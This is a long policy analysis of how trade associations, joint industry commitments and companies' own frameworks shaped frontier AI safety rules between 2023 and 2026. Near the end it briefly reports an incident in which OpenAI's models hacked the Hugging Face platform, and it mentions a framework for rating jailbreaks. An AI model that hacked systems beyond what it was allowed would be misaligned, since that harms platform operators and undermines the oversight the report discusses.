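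BSA also warned that published safety frameworks could provide "a roadmap for bad actors". This argument is hard to reconcile with the conduct of its own members Microsoft and OpenAI, which have published such frameworks, as have all other members of the Frontier Model Forum. A law could demand more detail than companies volunteer, but SB 53 as amended let developers remove information that would endanger security or reveal trade secrets.

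### What was cut before the laws passed

Three of the five state bills became law despite the associations' opposition. The table shows what legislators removed or softened and what is known about who asked for those changes.

| Bill | Result | Main cuts and concessions | Who asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | New state agency | Anthropic had input |
| SB 53 | Law, September 2025 | Audits; largest fine cut from $10 million to $1 million; contractors lost whistleblower protection | Opponents, whom the committee did not name |
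| RAISE Act | Law, December 2025 | Audits | Industry, according to NYU Stern; companies not named |
| SB 315 | Law, July 2026 | Deadline moved from 2027 to 2028; protection for proprietary information | A state agency, the group Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans |

Audit requirements were the first provisions cut in both California and New York. *Show Your Work*, a report from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says New York's were removed after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. In California, the committee said the cuts were meant "to address opposition concerns".

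BSA probably contributed to the cuts to California's bill. On 21 August 2025 it objected to the audits, to the definition of a dangerous capability, and to a reporting duty that could apply if a clerical error gave an employee access to a model's parameters. By 5 September the audits were gone, the definition had changed, and the reporting duty covered unauthorised access only if it led to death or injury. But BSA was not the only opponent, and a developer could have asked for the same changes in private.

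Other amendments did not give the associations what they wanted. CCIA, TechNet and CalChamber wanted the law to disregard developers' size, but legislators raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million. The final text also kept the 15-day reporting deadline and the special whistleblower rules the associations had objected to.

Illinois kept the audits in SB 315. The obvious difference is that two frontier developers endorsed the bill, which made it harder to argue that audits were impossible. But New York and California had already passed similar laws, so Illinois had less to add and more experience to draw on. Anthropic was also among those that asked for the amendments, which relaxed the timetable and added some requirements, so concessions to industry do not always come from a bill's opponents.

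### When associations backed Anthropic

In August 2025, TechNet (2025), CCIA and CTA asked a federal appeals court to let Anthropic appeal in a copyright case. A month later, all three opposed Anthropic's position on SB 53.

They gave it more help after the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk in 2026. On 4 March, BSA, CCIA, SIIA and TechNet wrote to the White House that giving any American company this designation would have "unintended consequences", according to CCIA (2026). CCIA, ITI, SIIA and TechNet then filed court briefs in California and Washington. They argued in a joint statement published by TechNet that the government should settle contract disputes through established channels rather than by blacklisting the company.

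The briefs seem to have helped. Jones (2026) reports in *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* that a Californian judge cited the associations' brief when she temporarily blocked the designation in March. She ruled for Anthropic in August, finding that the Pentagon had unlawfully punished it for its speech. But in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision under a different law. CCIA's president said that ruling should "alarm any government contractor".

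The associations had their own good reasons to file the brief. TechNet warned that the designation cast doubt on government contracts held by other companies that used Anthropic's models. The associations were defending predictable procurement, not the limits Anthropic wanted to place on military use of its models. Most members could therefore agree, and even an association that needed unanimity might have filed the brief.

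An association can still help a member that disagrees with it. Anthropic lost the argument inside TechNet over state safety bills, but TechNet supported it in two lawsuits. CCIA gave Anthropic similar help, although Anthropic is not known to have paid it dues. As Olson's theory would predict, a company can sometimes benefit from an association's work without joining.

### A joint letter without an association

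In July 2026, companies lobbied together without going through an association. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download. Constantin reports that Google and OpenAI signed and that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline.

Reports differ on when OpenAI signed. The web address of an earlier story on the same site describes OpenAI as absent, so it probably added its name after the letter came out, as Cohere did. OpenAI may have changed its mind, responded to pressure or taken longer to approve the text.

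The organisers of a letter like this cannot overrule anyone, but they can still dilute it by weakening the text to attract more names. Nothing suggests that they did so here. Nvidia had a clear commercial interest in the result, since people who run open models need chips. Google and OpenAI could sign without promising to release their own best models.

The safety question is also less one-sided than it is for audits. Outside researchers can study an open-weight model closely, and companies that use one do not depend on its developer. But a developer cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded, even if it turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic's refusal to sign could reflect this concern, its interest in selling access to closed models, or both.

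The letter made the disagreement easier to see than most association lobbying does, because anyone could check the signatures and notice that Anthropic's was missing. Anthropic was still a member of ITI when the association wrote to Congress about the chip bills a few weeks later, and Anthropic's dissent became public only when it resigned.

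## Joint safety commitments by frontier AI developers

Since 2023, frontier developers have made joint safety commitments in four main texts. A government or the European Commission convened the companies each time, and no trade association wrote the text. The texts therefore provide little evidence about how associations lobby, but they can be used to test whether a joint commitment matches what its weakest signatory would accept.

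### The four texts

In July 2023, the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection AI. The promises included having people try to make the companies' models do harmful things (red-teaming) and protecting the parameters of unreleased models from theft. They applied only to models more powerful than those already released, so no company had to change a product it was selling. The text set no penalties, although the Federal Trade Commission could have treated a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice. Four of the seven companies formed the Frontier Model Forum about a week after making the promises, according to AIwire's *Frontier Model Forum*. Nine more companies signed on to the promises over the following year.

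The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The 16 original signatories included Elon Musk's xAI, the French developer Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories repeated the promises of 2023 and added an important new promise to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains no penalty for breaking these promises.

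The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Independent experts chosen by the Commission drafted the code, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the big developers had their own workshops while other participants had far less access.

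On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan. The companies would monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking, accept independent audits, and have an independent committee of the board review progress. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and President Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

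| Text | Who produced it | Main American signatories | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Biden administration and the companies | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | No stated penalty |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | British and South Korean governments and the companies | The same six and xAI | No stated penalty |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Experts chosen by the European Commission | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI; xAI signed one chapter | Possible fines under the AI Act |
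| Joint Commitment, 2026 | White House and chief executives | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | No means of enforcement |

### The Frontier Model Forum's guidance

The Frontier Model Forum turns general promises like these into technical guidance. Its account of its governance does not cover how its board votes, so outsiders cannot tell whether one member could block a document.

Much of the Frontier Model Forum's guidance records what its members already do. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) sets out an "emerging industry consensus" on when a model's biological knowledge calls for more testing or stronger safeguards. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) examines how members choose which risks to cover and set thresholds. If a document describes only the practices that all six companies share, it will match the weakest company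 on each point, even if no company vetoed anything. Such a document can still help a new developer that has no framework.

The Forum has also done things that no single company could do alone. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, and its *AI Safety Fund* has paid out two rounds of research grants. In late 2026 it published a common scale for rating jailbreaks, techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes how to score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it helps with, and how easy it is to find and to use.

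In the announcement, executives from every member except Meta, five of the six, praised the scale. Meta might have disagreed with it or missed a deadline. The scale doesn't oblige a company to fix a jailbreak with a bad rating, so a reluctant member has little reason to resist it.

### Comparing the joint texts with companies' own frameworks

The table compares the Seoul text and the Forum's material with the frameworks that the Forum's six members had published by mid-2025.

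| Subject | Seoul commitments | Frontier Model Forum | Members' own frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Each company sets and explains its own | Guidance on types of threshold, and a core threshold for biological risk | All cover biological or chemical weapons; they differ on cyberattacks and on AI that speeds up AI research |
| Halting | No development or deployment if safeguards can't keep risk below the threshold | Members' safety reviews must be able to delay or suspend deployment | Some would stop development, others promise only to hold back a release |
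| Outside testing | "As appropriate" | Members must show that they support it | Largely at the developer's discretion |
| Publication | The framework and how the company is following it, with exceptions for secrecy | Members must publish guidelines for handling risk | All published a framework, but they promise different amounts of detail about test results |

The Seoul text requires every company to have thresholds but doesn't specify how strict they should be. Anthropic's policy called for stronger safeguards on a model that could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological or chemical weapon. Meta would hold back a model that gave significant help with an attack, but would stop developing it only if the model would uniquely enable the attack. A model that merely matched a dangerous tool already available might not meet that last condition. Both approaches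 satisfy the Seoul text, so it neither weakened Anthropic's threshold nor tightened Meta's.

The Seoul text is stricter about halting development than some of the frameworks written to comply with it. Signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep its risks below their thresholds. Microsoft promised to pause both development and deployment in that situation, and OpenAI would stop developing a model that reached its highest risk level until it had suitable safeguards. Amazon promised only not to deploy a model without suitable safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 report is also weaker than the Seoul text, describing thresholds at which work on a model "may be paused". If the weakest signatory had limited the joint text, it should not have required more than that signatory later promised in its own framework.

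But companies may agree to a strict promise because they don't expect to have to keep it. Each company sets its own threshold and judges whether its model has crossed it, so a reluctant company could sign the halting clause without giving up much. A company can also change its approach later if it explains the change publicly.

The commitment on outside testing fits the weakest-member claim better. A signatory must explain "how, if at all" outsiders help assess its risks, so it could comply by explaining that they don't. But most signatories, not just one, might have been reluctant to let outsiders test unreleased models, in which case the weak clause reflected their shared position and did not dilute it. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a report from April 2024 that three of four major developers had not yet given Britain's AI safety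 institute the pre-release access they had agreed to in November 2023.

The joint text called for companies to publish frameworks, which most signatories had not yet done. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs when they signed, and Google had done so just days earlier. The text therefore raised the minimum for publication, but it did little to ensure that the frameworks would be demanding.

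### What companies did after signing

In November 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* noted that only a handful of firms had published a framework. By spring 2025, twelve had. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks in February, around the time of the French summit. Three firms that did not belong to the Forum, xAI, Cohere and the Emirati company G42, also published their first frameworks then.

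The deadline seems to have mattered more than membership of an association. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum the day before the Seoul announcement and still took about nine months to publish their safety frameworks. The Seoul text can't fully explain why companies published, since the AI Act had become law in the meantime and they knew they would soon need something similar for Europe. But several signatories did something new after signing, which the text would not have required if it had merely described the weakest signatory's existing practice.

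Others were late and faced few consequences. Mistral AI had still not published a framework by spring 2025. xAI issued a draft in February 2025, promised a revised version within three months and released it in August. Google launched its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without publishing a safety report at the same time. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused it in an open letter of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was keeping them.

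*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 signatories' disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The low security score is hard to interpret because a company with good security may not want to describe it. Still, the wide range of overall scores counts against the idea that signing the same text brings every company down to the same level.

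*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the content of the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so even the highest-scoring developer could have gained 17 percentage points by copying its competitors.

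Almost none of the twelve frameworks specified the capabilities at which the company would pause development. This is a serious gap, because the Seoul text asked for clear processes for that situation. The weakness was partly in how companies carried out the joint commitment, not only in its wording. The scores depend on Stelling and colleagues' choice of criteria. A young industry can't yet calculate the chance of a catastrophe as precisely as an airline can. A long framework that scores well may also have little effect on what engineers do.

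There is no good evidence that signing the Seoul commitments made any company behave worse. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, graded eight developers in its *AI Safety Index*. Among the signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google a C, and xAI, Meta and Zhipu a D. The two non-signatories, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, got a D and a D-, about the same as the weakest signatories. However, two Chinese companies are a poor comparison group for American ones, and no study has followed similar signatories and non-signatories over time, as researchers did with Responsible Care.

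### Signing one chapter, or none

The EU code dealt with reluctant companies another way, by letting them refuse. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most powerful models. That chapter goes further than the Seoul commitments on outside testing, normally requiring developers to have independent experts evaluate these models unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

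xAI signed the safety chapter but rejected the other two, complaining that they would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused to sign any of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. The Commission kept the text as it was, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed all of it.

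In Underdal's terms, Meta was not indispensable and had no veto, because the AI Act applied to it anyway. By refusing to sign, it gave up a convenient way of showing compliance but gained no exemption. The reversion rule (what applies to a company that doesn't sign) therefore favoured a stronger text. At Seoul, by contrast, a company that refused would have had no obligation, and the two governments wanted a long list of names to announce.

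The signatures also show why ranking companies from strong to weak is misleading. xAI got one of the lower safety grades, yet it accepted the strictest of these safety texts while objecting to the copyright rules. Meta objected partly on legal grounds, which may have been valid, since a code that adds duties to a law also adds uncertainty for its signatories. If the drafters had needed everyone's consent to a single text, xAI's objection to the copyright rules could have blocked the safety rules too.

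Developers commented on every draft. The experts and the Commission still cared how many companies signed, and they may have softened some provisions in the hope of attracting Meta or keeping Google. The final text was still stricter than Seoul's, but one major American developer, Meta, did not sign it. Meta did sign the American agreement of 2026, which has no means of enforcement.

### Promises that depend on competitors

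Companies have also weakened their own frameworks without any joint text. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* to say that it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, determine that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than its competitor's.

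Other developers had similar provisions. From October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 made its adoption of some measures depend on what the rest of the industry did.

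Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised a policy that had committed it to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The new version separated the steps Anthropic would take by itself from those it thought the whole industry should take. Anthropic promised regular public reports on risk, but a pause now depended partly on whether it was ahead of its competitors. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told *TIME* that stopping alone would not help anyone if others carried on.

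Kaplan's argument is reasonable. If the most careful developer stops, the others may reach the same capabilities a few months later with fewer safeguards, and the careful one will have lost its influence over how the industry develops. But the argument applies whenever competition is strong, which is when a promise to pause would be most useful. A company under commercial pressure will also find it easy to believe that its rivals are being careless.

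These clauses are the best evidence for the rival explanation, that competition weakens safety commitments and associations have little to do with it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each tied their own safeguards to the behaviour of other companies, including companies that belong to none of the same bodies. The weakest developer in the market could therefore affect all three. Anthropic also needed no one's agreement to drop its promise, and its new policy contained a weaker commitment on halting than the Seoul text it had signed two years earlier.

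The clauses also suggest how a joint commitment could help. Suppose three developers will each keep an expensive safeguard if the other two do. If each suspects the others of cheating, all three may drop it, even though all would prefer to keep it. A body that checked all three and published the results could remove that suspicion. Checking is only enough if the companies prefer the safer outcome. A developer that would drop the safeguard whatever its competitors did would also need to face a penalty for dropping it.

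In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement describing each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signatories, who included the chief scientist of OpenAI and Kaplan of Anthropic, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together.

### The antitrust problem

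Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing that the industry slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Six days later, paying users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in California.

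*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a suit whose four named plaintiffs subscribe to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They argue that each company may decide by itself to slow down for safety, but that an agreement between competitors to do so gives subscribers a worse product for their money. They cite the executives' public replies to Amodei and the employees' statement from July as evidence of coordination. They don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

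In the United States, the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases, allows competitors to lobby the government together, even for a law that would reduce competition. It does not protect agreements among competitors to limit what they sell. AI developers therefore take less legal risk by lobbying together against a safety bill than by agreeing to delay their models.

Safety is not an automatic defence either. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society that had forbidden engineers to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court ruled that under antitrust law, competitors cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. A joint slowdown would face the same problem, because its purpose would be to reduce a competitive pressure that the companies consider dangerous.

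The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and executives who praise an essay on social media have not necessarily promised each other anything. Agreeing to share information about security flaws, or agreeing on how to rate a jailbreak, carries much less legal risk than agreeing on when to release products. Courts have also generally accepted open technical standards.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI thought the companies could start without one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. His concern is serious because companies that meet to discuss a slower pace could also keep prices up or agree on rules that new competitors can't afford to follow.

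Some commentators doubted the companies' motives too. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. A company in front may gain if everyone slows down. Albergotti suggested in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026) that spending billions on ever larger models might not be the best way to attract investors. Neither argument shows that a slowdown would be unsafe or that the executives were insincere.

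The White House agreement came seventeen days after Amodei's essay. Four of its six signatories (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) had publicly endorsed a slower pace, but the four points in Duball's account do not include slowing down. This gap makes the agreement the strongest candidate for dilution among the joint commitments.

However, President Trump was probably a bigger obstacle than the weakest company. Meta and Nvidia may have resisted a slowdown, but Trump had already rejected the calls for regulation and wanted American companies to stay ahead of China. No White House agreement was possible without him. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists his opposition, competition and the pursuit of profit as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. The lawsuit gave the companies another reason to avoid the subject. Some of the four may also have wanted a slowdown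 less than their public statements implied.

The agreement they did sign is stronger than the Seoul text in one respect, because it calls for independent audits, whereas Seoul left outside evaluation to each company. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the agreement "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a step towards a standard for self-regulation but thought it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

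### A standards body without a regulator

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning a permanent body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They are modelling it on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch the new body by early 2027, without government oversight.

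Most American brokers have to belong to FINRA by law. It can fine them or ban them from the business, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. An AI body without government oversight would probably have none of these advantages. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the developers had first wanted federal oversight, which fits The Information's account. They may have settled for self-regulation because they could not get anything else.

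Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies, and each can damage the others' reputations. Duball traces the latest push for safety to a single incident, in which OpenAI's models hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The incident gives every developer a reason to care about its competitors' testing, just as nuclear operators came to care about one another's safety after Three Mile Island.

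But frontier developers compete for customers much more than nuclear operators did, and no federal agency has power over their models comparable to the nuclear regulator's power to close a plant. The state laws on safety frameworks and the European Commission's power to restrict a model's sale in the EU give an AI standards body some of the backing that Responsible Care lacked. However, a company can satisfy the state laws with an undemanding framework.

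The value of the audits will also depend on what the auditors examine. The White House agreement calls for boards to review reports on internal controls, which could easily become a check on paperwork, as Responsible Care's audits may have been. An inspector would learn more by trying to break a model's safeguards or tracing what happened after an employee raised a concern. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about security months before the Hugging Face incident and that the company had ignored them.

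Business partners could apply some of the missing pressure, as chemical manufacturers did to their distributors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to other developers and could ask for an audit in return. But they also compete with some of those developers, so refusing to supply a competitor could bring another antitrust suit.

Expulsion would be a weak penalty unless customers or governments required membership, because an expelled developer could skip the body's tests and release its models sooner than the members.

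## Leaving, forming a rival coalition or staying

Companies can also leave a joint body by choice. Anthropic left ITI in September 2026 and kept lobbying on its own. In other industries, companies have left in groups, set up rival bodies, or stayed and complained. Some associations have also removed members.

### Three bills on chip exports

The three bills that divided Anthropic and ITI deal with different ways China could obtain advanced chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act would temporarily ban sales of the best chips and let Congress review licences for others. The Chip Security Act would make companies track the AI chips they export, to catch smugglers. The MATCH Act would push American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines. According to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bills, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved them 42–2, 42–0 and 36–8 between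 January and April 2026.

Senators then put all three into a package of amendments to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Few legislators will vote against the whole bill to stop three clauses, so opponents had to have them removed before the vote. ITI asked the House and Senate Armed Services Committees to remove them. The Senate package had already shortened one restriction in the AI OVERWATCH Act from two years to 18 months, but Axios' *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* reports that ITI called 18 months "an eternity".

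ITI had opposed mandatory chip tracking for at least a year. In a September 2025 letter, it warned that tracking requirements and "burdensome restrictions on chip exports" could slow the adoption of American AI abroad. It made a similar case in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, just before the committee voted on that bill. It accepted there that companies might have sound commercial reasons to check where their chips were, and objected only to a government mandate.

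ITI's opposition to tracking may predate Anthropic's dissent, so it could have survived under a unanimity rule. It is unclear whether Anthropic had joined ITI by September 2025.

Meanwhile, Anthropic was itself lobbying for stricter limits. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) describes a February meeting between Dario Amodei and Senator Elizabeth Warren, who announced the same day that she would introduce a bipartisan bill to ban some chip sales to China.

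When Anthropic resigned, ITI's spokesperson went further than claiming a "broad consensus", saying, "Our membership is aligned that these bills undermine the American tech stack". Anthropic's departure made that claim more accurate. ITI gave no count of members for and against, and companies such as Google and OpenAI may have agreed with the letter or just not minded it.

### What happened to the bills

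The White House and the technology industry opposed the bills in August 2026, according to Semafor. The bills' prospects improved in November for a reason unconnected with Anthropic. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) describes how a national security scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led to hearings in Congress and revived the bills. The administration was still reluctant. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw no need for further limits on Nvidia's older chips, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

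Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that he was the last legislator whose approval the negotiators needed.

The negotiated terms would bar sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell processors to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The terms are softer in places than some supporters wanted. The Commerce Department could require inventory monitoring instead of location tracking, and foreign toolmakers such as ASML could service restricted machines in China with American permission. Congress had not passed the defence bill as of 4 December. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety campaign group, told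 Marketplace that the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing was as high as 65%.

Anthropic's exit probably contributed little to the bills' progress. They had cleared their committee and entered the Senate package before the company left, and their later progress followed the scandal. ITI does not appear to have changed its position publicly.

Nvidia seems to have conceded more about the feasibility of chip tracking than the associations did. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking the bill required. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the same requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia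 put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

If Foster's account is right, the association gave Congress a technical objection that Nvidia, its best-known member, did not share. Nvidia may still have opposed the bill, since a company can oppose a rule it is able to follow, and it may have been glad to let the association raise the objection.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to use software that can track them for government audits. At the Senate hearing three days later, Senator Jim Banks complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting an earlier chip bill and that Huang was now "saying you're for it". Nvidia was under heavy political pressure and may have been telling senators what they wanted to hear. Still, the company with the clearest commercial reason to oppose the bills was conceding part of the argument,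 while ITI's opposition remained on record.

### What ITI lost

If Anthropic paid ITI about as much as Accenture did, its dues would have been just over 1% of ITI's 2021 revenue. ITI could replace that money with one new member. ITI also had to consider members on the other side, such as Nvidia, which could threaten to leave too.

Anthropic also kept its ties to the companies it disagreed with after leaving ITI. Reuters describes Amazon and Nvidia, both ITI members, as major backers of Anthropic. As their business partner, Anthropic can argue with them about chips outside ITI's committees.

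The dispute is weak evidence about AI safety commitments, because a company can be strict about who may buy chips and lax about testing its own models. The case shows that ITI will lobby against a member's known wishes and accept its resignation, but not who decided the matter, because the majority, Nvidia and ITI's staff all seem to have been on the same side in September.

### Where Anthropic stayed

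Anthropic stayed in TechNet when the association opposed SB 53, supported a federal ban on state AI laws and criticised the audits in Illinois. ITI also supported the ban in 2025, but it is uncertain whether Anthropic was a member then.

Anthropic may have had practical reasons to leave ITI over chip exports but stay in TechNet, which opposed SB 53, even if it didn't care more about chip exports than about safety law. TechNet works on hundreds of bills in state capitals, where a young company has few lobbyists of its own, and SB 53 became law despite TechNet's opposition. ITI wrote its letter while the chip bills were still undecided. By then, Anthropic was also doing so much federal lobbying of its own that it may have needed ITI less.

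### Earlier departures

Other associations have lost much bigger members. The table gives the main cases.

| Association | Who left | Reason | Position before | Position after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Chamber of Commerce | PG&E, PNM Resources, Exelon and Apple, 2009 | Climate policy | Opposed the main climate bill in Congress | Challenged federal climate regulation in court in 2010 |
| BusinessEurope | Unilever, 2014 | Reportedly climate policy | Resisted stricter EU climate measures | Still opposed several in 2020 |
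| American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers | Shell and Total, 2019; BP, 2020 | Climate policy, including the Paris agreement and carbon pricing | Did not endorse the Paris goals | Campaigned against stricter federal car emission rules |
| American Petroleum Institute (API) | Total, 2021 | Methane rules, electric cars and carbon pricing | Had not endorsed a carbon price | Endorsed one two months later |
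| PhRMA | AbbVie, 2022; Teva and AstraZeneca, 2023 | Companies gave little explanation; commentators pointed to a 2022 law on drug prices | Opposed the law | Sued to overturn part of it |
| Grocery Manufacturers Association (GMA) | Campbell, Nestlé, Mars, Unilever and others, 2017–18 | Food labelling, health and sustainability | Fought state labelling laws | New chief executive, name and agenda by 2020 |

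There are no reliable public figures for the dues lost in any of these cases, which prevents a direct test of whether associations respond to the lost money or to the embarrassment.

The companies that left the US Chamber in 2009 had different interests from most of its members. Exelon and PG&E generated much of their electricity from nuclear power, so a price on carbon would have hurt coal-burning competitors more than them. Nike gave up its board seat but remained a member. That made its disagreement public, but Nike still paid dues and had less say in how the Chamber spent them.

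Unilever had less to give up by leaving BusinessEurope because it had no company vote there. InfluenceMap's *CEOs Challenge Industry Associations on Climate Policy* (2021) explains that BusinessEurope's direct members are national federations and that companies can only join a separate advisory and support group. Leaving did not end Unilever's efforts to change other associations. Five years later, its chief executive wrote to those it still belonged to and demanded that they align their climate positions with Unilever's.

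Total left API in January 2021, and API endorsed carbon pricing that March. But Joe Biden also became president that January, and Shell and BP, which already supported a carbon price, were still members. Total's departure might have helped the two companies win the argument, or API might have changed its position without it.

AbbVie, Teva and AstraZeneca probably left PhRMA for the opposite reason. If they left because PhRMA had failed to stop the government from negotiating drug prices, they wanted a more effective opponent of regulation, or saw no point in paying for an ineffective one. Threats to leave can therefore push an association towards weaker rules as well as stricter ones. PhRMA was already fighting the law, though, so it probably had little more to offer them.

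### A new food coalition

The Grocery Manufacturers Association (GMA) changed the most. It had campaigned against a 2013 ballot measure in Washington State that would have required labels on genetically modified food, and in 2016 a judge fined it $18 million for concealing which companies had paid for the campaign. Some members had come to think fighting labels made shoppers suspicious. Campbell Soup announced its support for compulsory national labelling in January 2016 and said in July 2017 that it would leave the association. Others followed, including Nestlé, Mars, Unilever, Tyson, Hershey and Kraft Heinz.

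In July 2018 the American arms of Danone, Mars, Nestlé and Unilever formed the Sustainable Food Policy Alliance, which later called for a price on carbon. Four companies with similar brands could agree on this more easily than the many members of the Grocery Manufacturers Association (GMA), who sold everything from flour to soft drinks. In 2020 the GMA renamed itself the Consumer Brands Association and concentrated on matters such as packaging and supply chains, so the subjects it worked on had changed at least as much as its views on food regulation.

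A splinter coalition may still have less influence than the association it left. InfluenceMap compared three groups of chief executives with the main business associations in Europe, Japan and the United States. The chief executives' groups supported climate policy more, although they and the associations represented many similar companies. But they lobbied much less, averaging 16% on a scale where anything above 25% counts as highly active, compared with 37% for the associations. The chief executives mostly made general statements, while the associations worked on the details of particular laws.

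These groups were not splinter coalitions, and InfluenceMap had not fully checked how far their memberships overlapped. Even so, the comparison suggests that a new AI safety coalition would need to comment on bills in detail. Officials who receive an association's clause-by-clause objections to a bill will learn little from a rival letter that supports responsible AI in general.

### When the association removes members

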